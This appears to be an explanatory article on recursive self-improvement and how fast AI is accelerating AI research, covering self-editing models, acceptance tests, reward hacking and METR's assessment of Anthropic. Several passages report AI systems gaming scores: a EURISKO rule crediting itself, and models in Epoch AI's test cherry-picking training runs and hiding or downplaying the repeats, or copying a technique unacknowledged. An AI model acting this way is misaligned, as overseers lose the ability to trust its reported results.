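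The evolved agent got close to its final level sooner, after roughly 20 steps compared with roughly 40. That could be an early sign of a faster improver, but results varied too much between runs for three runs on each side to settle the question, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The conditions were fairly favourable to the evolved agent, since one of the three kinds of task used to select it was improving the prompts and feedback loops of other AI agents. On Weco's scale of self-improvement, an agent reaches level 2 when it becomes a stronger improver than the one that produced it. As 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes, the company claims only level 1, which means that self-improvement yields more than human development for the same resources.

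### Models that edit their own weights

All the agents in these experiments kept the same underlying model weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a model could improve its own weights without training. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a place to run code. They blocked the calculation that ordinary training uses to adjust parameters, so the model had to work out which weights to change and write a program to change them. In each session it could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit.

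In the main experiment, the model also got one test on a reserved set of problems before deciding whether to submit an edit. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models from the same family did badly. The smallest made no edit, and the one with nine billion parameters submitted a change that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

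The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer of a certain type, after which the model reached its length limit less often. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it hit that limit. On one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times and never answered. A model that stops in time is more useful, but it is not necessarily better at diagnosing and editing weights.

Fan and colleagues show that accuracy rose over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights. The same model made eight separate attempts, and each edit it submitted replaced the previous one. Because the edited model never made an edit, the experiment demonstrates self-improvement in the ordinary sense but does not test recursive gain.

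Zhang and Li did let the edited model make the next edit. Their system, SelfWrite, started with a different 27-billion-parameter model and ran for five generations. In each generation, the current model made edits in eight separate sessions, and the system kept the edit that most improved accuracy on 500 hidden problems, if any did. The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 percentage points, and the fifth gained nothing. On another 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

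The gains are small and need careful interpretation. The model answered each problem four times, so a gain of 0.10 points amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000. The total gain on the separate problems was 29 answers. The pattern of gains doesn't suggest that the editor was getting better, but it doesn't rule that out, because later improvements may have been harder to find. Later editors could also read records of earlier attempts, which might have helped even an unchanged model. The experiment lacked a parallel run in which the original model wrote the edits in all five generations, with access to the same records. Comparing the two runs would show whether the edited models were better editors.

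### Improving the training of later models

AI can also improve the code and methods used to train its successors. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini models to suggest changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and a search procedure keeps good versions as starting points for more suggestions. In Gemini's training code, AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a small program that handles one heavy calculation on a chip. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's total training time fell by about 1%. AlphaEvolve thus helps train Gemini models that can later power it.

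Judging by those two percentages, the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only around 5%, so larger gains have to come from other parts of the code. Google has a small recursive gain if the gain is measured in the chip time needed to train the next model. But training the same model 1% faster does not make it better at finding faster kernels.

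Some of its successors work on problems whose solutions could change the models' abilities. Engineers have used the same approach to rearrange code in large data centres and to speed up encryption on Google's AI chips, according to Chen, Wang and Qu. Another system, POISE, searches for new reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. A better algorithm could produce a model better at AI research, including the search for such algorithms. To show this, researchers would have to run the search with the new model and compare its performance with the old model's.

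It can also be hard to tell whether a result is due to the model. Chen, Wang and Qu cite controlled studies in which the success of such searches depended heavily on the surrounding program, for instance on whether it used its budget for many quick attempts or a few thorough ones. In another system, LEVI, a better search program could make up for a smaller model. If people wrote the search program, a more impressive discovery may be due to their improvements to it rather than to a better model.

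A-Evolve-Training automates more of the research process than any of these. People set the goal and the range of options, and the system then ran the whole post-training stage of a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement, in four rounds over several weeks. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched runs, evaluated the results and selected which changes to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

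The leaderboard measured how well the system had trained a model, but not whether the new model could run the next round of training better. To test that, researchers could have the old and new models each run the same project to train a third model. If each attempt again took several weeks, repeating the comparison often enough to rule out luck would take months, unless they had enough chips to run all the attempts at once.

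## How an AI loop decides which changes to keep

Most changes to an AI system make it worse or have no effect. In Weco AI's eight-day run, the loop kept only seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Later versions inherit any bad change the loop accepts, so the acceptance criterion matters at least as much as the supply of ideas. Developers can require a proof that a change will help, keep changes that raise a test score, or ask an expert to judge the result. Most working loops use test scores.

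### Proof

The Gödel machine has the strictest criterion. Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in a technical report, *Gödel Machines*, and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, lists what the machine starts with. Besides a program for its ordinary work, which may be quite poor, it has:

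- **axioms** that describe its hardware, its own software and whatever its designers know about its surroundings;
- **a utility function**, a formula for what the machine should maximise, such as the total reward it can expect in future;
- **a proof searcher**, which generates pairs consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The search continues until it finds a valid proof of a statement of this form:

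expected utility if the machine rewrites itself now > expected utility if it keeps its current program

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes everything the current program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose a machine earns 10 points an hour and can prove that another 100 hours of searching will yield a program that earns 15. It has already found a rewrite that would earn 12 points an hour immediately but delete the proof searcher, ending any further search. With 1,000 hours left, the rewrite is worth 12,000 points and waiting is worth 100 × 10 + 900 × 15 = 14,500, so the machine waits. With 150 hours left, the rewrite is worth 1,800 points and waiting is worth 1,750, so the machine rewrites itself.

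The left-hand side also covers the whole future, including any rewrites the new program would make. A change that looked good at first but led to a harmful one would fail the test. In an interview with Serious Science, Schmidhuber gave this answer to the worry that later changes might undo the benefit of the first.

Nobody can use this criterion to improve a language model. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classes the Gödel machine with methods that search all possible programs up to some length, which would find any provable improvement but take far too long. About 10³⁰ programs are 100 bits long, or roughly a dozen characters of code, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

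A better way to search for proofs would help, and AI agents can now prove famous theorems, but the bigger obstacle is the lack of axioms to reason from. Whether a new mix of training data produces a better model depends on how people write, what they ask for and how billions of parameters respond to training. Nobody has axioms from which all that follows, so researchers find out by training the model. Yampolskiy cites Nivel and Thórisson, who concluded that experiment is the only tractable way for a program to improve itself.

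Gödel also showed that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms, so the machine would miss some useful rewrites even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much about such rewrites either. That seems wrong in practice, since AI developers constantly adopt improvements they have tested but can't prove.

### Test scores

A test score is much easier to get than a proof, because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests thousands of times without supervision. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 iterations required at least 800 graded attempts at coding tasks, far more than any expert would want to review.

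Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% judged their changes against a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests, an answer key or a number to maximise. Nearly all the systems that work on science are in this group, because they use multiple-choice questions and problems with known answers. Doing well on these shows that a system knows a lot of science, but it doesn't show that the system can decide what to ask, which is much of a scientist's work.

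Tan and colleagues counted 55 improvement loops across 22 fields and ranked the fields by how hard it is to check practical work. The easiest check is running a test or matching an answer, followed by running a simulation, reproducing a reported result, carrying out a procedure with a physical instrument, and asking experts to apply a rubric when there is no known right answer. All but two of the loops, one in robotic manipulation and a narrow one that classifies legal charges, were in fields where tests, simulations or reproduced results are enough to check the work. The number of loops rose from 22 to 55 in August 2026, but none of the 33 additions needed a check harder than a simulation.

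It is hard to explain where people build loops by models' existing ability alone. Tan and colleagues compared 17 fields and found that those that were harder to check had fewer loops, even after allowing for models' knowledge of each field (a partial correlation of −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). After allowing for ease of checking, the correlation between models' knowledge and loops was 0.45, which could be chance in so small a sample. Models' knowledge of economics, law, history and philosophy is about as good as their knowledge of some fields with working loops. The rankings behind these results involve judgement.

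AI systems will probably improve fastest at the parts of AI research where results can be scored, such as making a kernel faster or reducing training loss on a fixed budget. They will probably improve more slowly at deciding which question deserves a month of computing time, because it may take years to find out whether that decision was right. Skills can carry over from one kind of work to another, as AIDE²'s gains did to weather forecasting, but that task was also scored.

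### When a loop optimises the test

A test is a stand-in for what the developers want. A loop that tries thousands of changes and keeps the ones that score highest will also keep any that raise the score without bringing the system closer to what the developers want. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

The problem is at least as old as EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981. It worked by rules of thumb, and it could write new rules, change old ones and rate how useful each had been. It designed fleets for a space-battle game and won the national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the game's rules. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (赵志民, 2026), an introduction to RSI from the Chinese group Datawhale, describes one EURISKO rule that rose almost to the top of the ratings without discovering anything important. The rule added its own name to the list of discoverers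 whenever another rule made a discovery.

If a model does the judging, its standards can change as it trains. In Meta-Rewarding, a language model answers questions, grades its answers and then grades its own grading, and developers train it on the results. 赵志民 reports that the model gradually came to favour high scores when grading its own grading. High scores do no harm if the answers are still ranked correctly, but if almost every answer gets five out of five, the scores no longer show which answers to learn from, and training continues on whatever small differences remain.

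A system that writes its own training data can also reinforce its own mistakes. R-Zero has no answer key for the maths problems it invents, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver makes the same mistake in six attempts out of ten, training makes that mistake more likely. This risk grows as the problems get harder, which fits R-Zero's decline after a few rounds. An older method, STaR, avoids some of this by training only on reasoning that leads to the known correct answer, so it needs problems that come with answers.

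The usual remedy for reward hacking is to choose between versions using hidden tests. AIDE² does this, and 虎嗅网 reports that its rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% on a family of tasks not used for selection. That is a large drop given that reducing reward hacking was not the system's goal, but the rate is still high. Researchers would need a parallel run that selected versions by visible scores to find out how much of the drop came from hiding the tests.

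Developers can also put the evaluator where the system can't edit it, as Tan and colleagues do. This would have stopped EURISKO's rule from adding its name to the records, but it would not stop a system from exploiting a flaw in the test, so developers need hidden tests as well. The figures for AIDE² don't show the separate effects of hiding tests and preventing edits, because hidden data are also out of the agent's reach.

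RRSI, a system for improving the program around a model, tries to reject suspicious changes before they spread. A critic looks for edits that seem to target one benchmark, and a pruner removes changes that are too small, too expensive or no longer useful. 虎嗅网 reports that RRSI scored up to 6.0 percentage points higher than a version without these restraints on the tasks used to improve the program, and up to 4.3 points higher on unseen benchmarks.

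### The cost of checking

Testing many versions of an AI system takes a lot of computation. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this computation in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Their "RSI tax" is the number of tokens a system uses to propose, make and test changes, whether or not it keeps them. They ran six methods on the same series of tasks, 105 in software repositories and 89 in a command-line terminal, using two models for each method. They scored the system on each task before it could learn from that task.

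Three of the methods test candidate changes by running the agent again on recent tasks. In these methods, the tests used between 74.8% and 93.6% of the RSI tax, the tokens spent on improvement. They used about half to three fifths of all tokens, including those spent on the tasks themselves.

| Method | Average score | Tokens used (billions) | Share of all tokens spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
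| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 | None |
| Simple notes | 59.2% | 0.95 | None |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 48% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 54% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 | 61% |

The simple method did best. After every four tasks, the model reviewed any it had failed and revised a short note, which it read before later tasks. It kept each new note without testing whether it was better than the old one. EvoSkill, by contrast, used 497 million tokens on one series of tasks to retest versions it already had, and 182 million on the tasks themselves.

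Testing may still be worthwhile despite these results. The note-keeping method also used scores to learn which tasks it had failed, but those scores came from work it was already doing. The other methods judged each candidate on only two to four recent tasks, which is a weak test, and had at most 89 tasks over which to make up for the tokens spent on testing. A company that uses an improved agent millions of times could justify far more checking. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of money, since reading a token usually costs less than writing one, and about 98% of the extra tokens for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill came from reading.

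Less testing may be enough to decide which changes to keep. A system called ELITE replaces most of the testing with a model's judgement of the code. It makes several versions of a coding agent, reads their code and merges the changes that seem compatible, without using task scores to choose between them. 虎嗅网 reports that ELITE scored 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro in about a ninth of the time that the Darwin Gödel Machine's method took to score 86.7%. The researchers still had to run the benchmark to find out how good the model's judgement was.

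### Expert judgement

Much of AI research has no ready-made score, so a colleague has to judge whether a paper's result is new, whether the evidence supports it and whether it matters. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on this kind of judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the experiment that Salvaggio cites. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results like conference submissions. They didn't use blind peer review, which would have been easier to arrange, because they consider it too erratic to measure research ability.

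One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for chips. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

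The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small tests that gave little evidence either way. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

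The agents could also consult AI reviewers, whose comments included many of the objections the human experts later made. A reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. An AI judge that reliably recognised good research would be very useful for training better research agents, but these results don't show that one exists, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

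Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the scores were far below the acceptance standard, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own agent program produced nearly all the same failures.

Owen and Bye combined a score with human judgement in Epoch AI's October 2026 test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to match a human training technique they had not seen. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it slowed training and achieved only 15% for the same training time. Sol had apparently adapted known methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

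Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and using the best scores. If a useless technique's scores vary randomly around zero gain, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average show a gain of about 1.5 points. The models' transcripts show that they had recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its own repeats out. Owen and Bye had to check the work closely to find out what the scores meant.

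Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking of this kind. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results. Because the two tests used different models and tasks, they can't establish that a numerical target encourages score-chasing, although that is plausible.

Newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but they had an advantage because their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of the human technique, and it did not acknowledge the copying. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* article reported that five models had also fallen short of the target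 on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success.

These failures matter more for the AI loop if much of AI development is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress comes from open-ended research and how much from raising well-defined scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, agents with poor research judgement could still speed up progress a great deal.

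## How much AI is speeding up AI research inside companies

Most of the figures AI companies publish measure things that are easy to count, such as how much code their staff produce and how long their agents run. How fast the research itself advances is harder to measure.

### Code, agent hours and staff estimates

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, up from a few per cent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024, when their output was flat. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

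Some of the code AI writes is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so it probably didn't save four years of work.

Anthropic also tests each new Claude model's research skills by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Progress in judgement has been slower. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the person's choice 51% of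 the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the comparisons, and Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice left room for improvement.

Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug.

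The same agents still need a lot of help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents do very little high-level planning. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it also had far more chips than in 2025. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these figures.

Another approach is to ask the staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would help Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour without AI, and considers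 a gain that large very unlikely.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed people about their use of AI tools. The median self-reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4- to twofold in the value of the work (METR 2026). Even the smaller figure may be too high, since programmers in an earlier METR experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a May review of Anthropic's survey evidence, METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

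### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out how much more research an eightfold increase in code might represent. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. The simplest model is then:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more code raises research output by about 0.5%. If code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

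Kwa's estimate of the gain stays close to 2.8 for a wide range of assumptions about how well coding and other research work can replace each other. One might expect a smaller gain, because code is of little use unless somebody has thought about what to run. In response, Kwa supposes that code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, and that a researcher spends four hours a day on each. If AI made coding instant, the researcher could spend all eight hours on the other work. That would double the other work, so the researcher would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much, so if they use their time sensibly, the extra code must be useful even without a matching increase in other work.

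It may be wrong to assume that people use their time sensibly and that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. Writing code with AI is fun, and people use it to build tools that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. AI may also use more lines for the same job. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's earlier experiment that it uses 1.83 times as many, which reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold. In a model where AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, research output is then multiplied by only 1.8 to 2.1. If half of the new code were padding and half of the rest were useless, the real increase in code would be twofold and research output would be multiplied by only 1.4.

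The estimate could also be higher, because Kwa gets 2.8 by assuming that AI doesn't help with other work. A 30% boost there would raise it to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Even if researchers get 2.8 times as much done, models won't improve 2.8 times as fast, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computation)^0.45. With the same chips, 2.8 times as much labour makes research 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times as much labour.

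### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct method is to look at how fast the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

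METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers errors in each model's score but not uncertainty about which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The result also depends on how the index spaces tasks by difficulty, because a rise from 150 to 160 represents as much progress as a rise from 140 to 150 only if the spacing is right. Under other reasonable assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

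When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make the lower figure misleading. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

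The unreleased models make a lasting speedup more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with progress otherwise at its old rate. The unreleased models continue the faster trend, which is hard to reconcile with a single jump.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but bad at open-ended research. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the company's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

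### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Hiring is a more plausible cause, and one Anthropic researcher said it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and other causes for roughly 0.2.

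Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

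That leaves readers depending on METR's judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR is funded by donations. But METR needs companies to give it access, and it disclosed that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The result does at least go against what some well-informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

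### Why doubling progress takes much faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

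1. Cotra measures capability by effective compute. Training computation keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If they used to supply half of the total, they now have to improve three times as fast (half the old pace from chips plus one and a half from algorithms makes two). If they used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
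2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments on chips. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that the supply of chips for experiments has not sped up. Labour then has an elasticity of 0.5, so making algorithms improve three times as fast takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. The full range is four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the past, hiring and more chips made up for this. At twice the pace, the easy ideas run out twice as fast while hiring continues at its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Several months into the acceleration, Cotra estimates that researchers need to be about 10 times as fast.

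To see how the third step works, suppose that a year of progress at the old pace makes the next improvement twice as hard to find, and that hiring doubles the workforce each year. The two effects cancel out, so the pace stays the same. After a year at twice the old pace, improvements would be four times as hard to find, but the workforce would still only have doubled. If AI made researchers six times as fast at the start of that year, it would have to make them twelve times as fast by the end to sustain the doubled pace.

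Being 10 times as fast also differs from having 10 times as many colleagues, because colleagues have to coordinate and sometimes duplicate each other's work. Cotra compares being 10 times as fast to a time warp in which every researcher lives through 10 days for each day outside. By this standard, Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speedup through hiring, however many people it added.

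The answer depends heavily on the measured acceleration. The table applies the first two steps to several of METR's estimates, on the assumptions that half of all progress previously came from algorithms and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace compared with before | Needed pace of algorithmic progress | Needed speed of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
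| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 therefore runs from a modest boost to a transformation of the job. The same steps can be applied in reverse to Kwa's estimate. If researchers work 2.5 times as fast, algorithms would improve about 1.6 times as fast and the overall pace would be about 1.3 times as fast, well below METR's central figure. Kwa estimated only the effect of coding agents, using figures from the second quarter of 2026, so later models and help with other work could explain part of the gap. Hiring or an index that overstates the acceleration could also explain some of it.

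Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff now report being about 12 times as fast, close to the calculated 10. But the agreement is weak support, because the calculation could easily have produced 3 or 20, and the staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated that figure as very loose evidence.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

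The size of the speedup matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for it. Anthropic says the current version of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold, one of which is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says even its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to doing this.

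The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which would take more than making researchers twice as productive. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" this doubling relative to both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it achieved without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

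In April 2026, Anthropic said it was "well short of" such a doubling. In its August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, it said publicly that the acceleration was still less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the company also considered it plausible that it had passed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but said Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

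By November, Cotra had read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

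Zinner notes that both November statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. It also makes sense for a warning to take expectations into account, because benchmark scores rise only after researchers have done the work behind them, and a company that waits for the scores may act too late. Anthropic admits that it noticed one significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a measurement, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

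Whether the pace had already doubled by November depends largely on the baseline. METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may include an unusually slow period for Anthropic. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly. If that progress was 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.6 and miss the threshold. Cotra's case is therefore plausible, but the published figures don't prove it, even if METR is right about AI's share.

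### Growth in staff and chips

All of these estimates come from a period when AI companies were hiring people and adding chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but computation kept growing at its usual rate. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if AI gave researchers no further help. Kwa also considers a company whose computation grows eightfold in two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as fast. Its research would become about five times as fast, because the faster researchers would contribute a factor of 2 and the extra chips a factor of 2.5.

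The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI contributes to faster AI progress, at least at Anthropic and on tasks with clear answers. It does not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because nobody has observed a leading company while its staff and chips stayed fixed. This difference matters for Cotra's third step. If AI made researchers 10 times as fast and then stopped improving their work, progress would jump and then slow again as ideas became harder to find. Each new model has to speed up research by more than the last one did to keep the pace doubled, and by a wider margin to increase it further.

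*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much that outlook depends on a growing supply of chips.

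## Knowledge that helps to produce knowledge

Nobody knows how much of Anthropic's speedup would last if the company stopped adding staff and chips. Economists face the same problem with science as a whole, where the number of researchers has grown for most of the past century. They have had much longer to study it, but they disagree about what the data show.

### Why discovery gets both easier and harder

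Instruments help people make discoveries by showing them things they could not see before, as the microscope did with bacteria. A good notation removes steps from a calculation. Most people can multiply 48 by 27 on paper, but few could multiply XLVIII by XXVII without converting the numerals first. Methods let researchers reuse other people's work. Sunehag's example is NumPy, a library for the programming language Python, in which a single command solves a system of linear equations using routines that specialists have already written. Results help too, because a mathematician can rely on a theorem without proving it again.

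Economists call discoveries that are especially useful for producing further knowledge "inventions of a method of invention". In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) expect that AI would raise productivity growth for a long time if it turned out to be such an invention.

But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Galileo found Jupiter's four largest moons in 1610 with a small telescope, while physicists looking for new particles today use an accelerator 27 kilometres around. Newcomers also have more to learn before they can contribute. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 finding by the economist Benjamin Jones that inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams as knowledge grows.

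### The Jones model

In 1995 another economist, Charles Jones, combined the two effects in one equation. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units, it is:

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the stock of knowledge, and **Ȧ** ("A-dot") is how much new knowledge researchers add to it each year.
- **L** is the number of researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) is the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. If λ is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.
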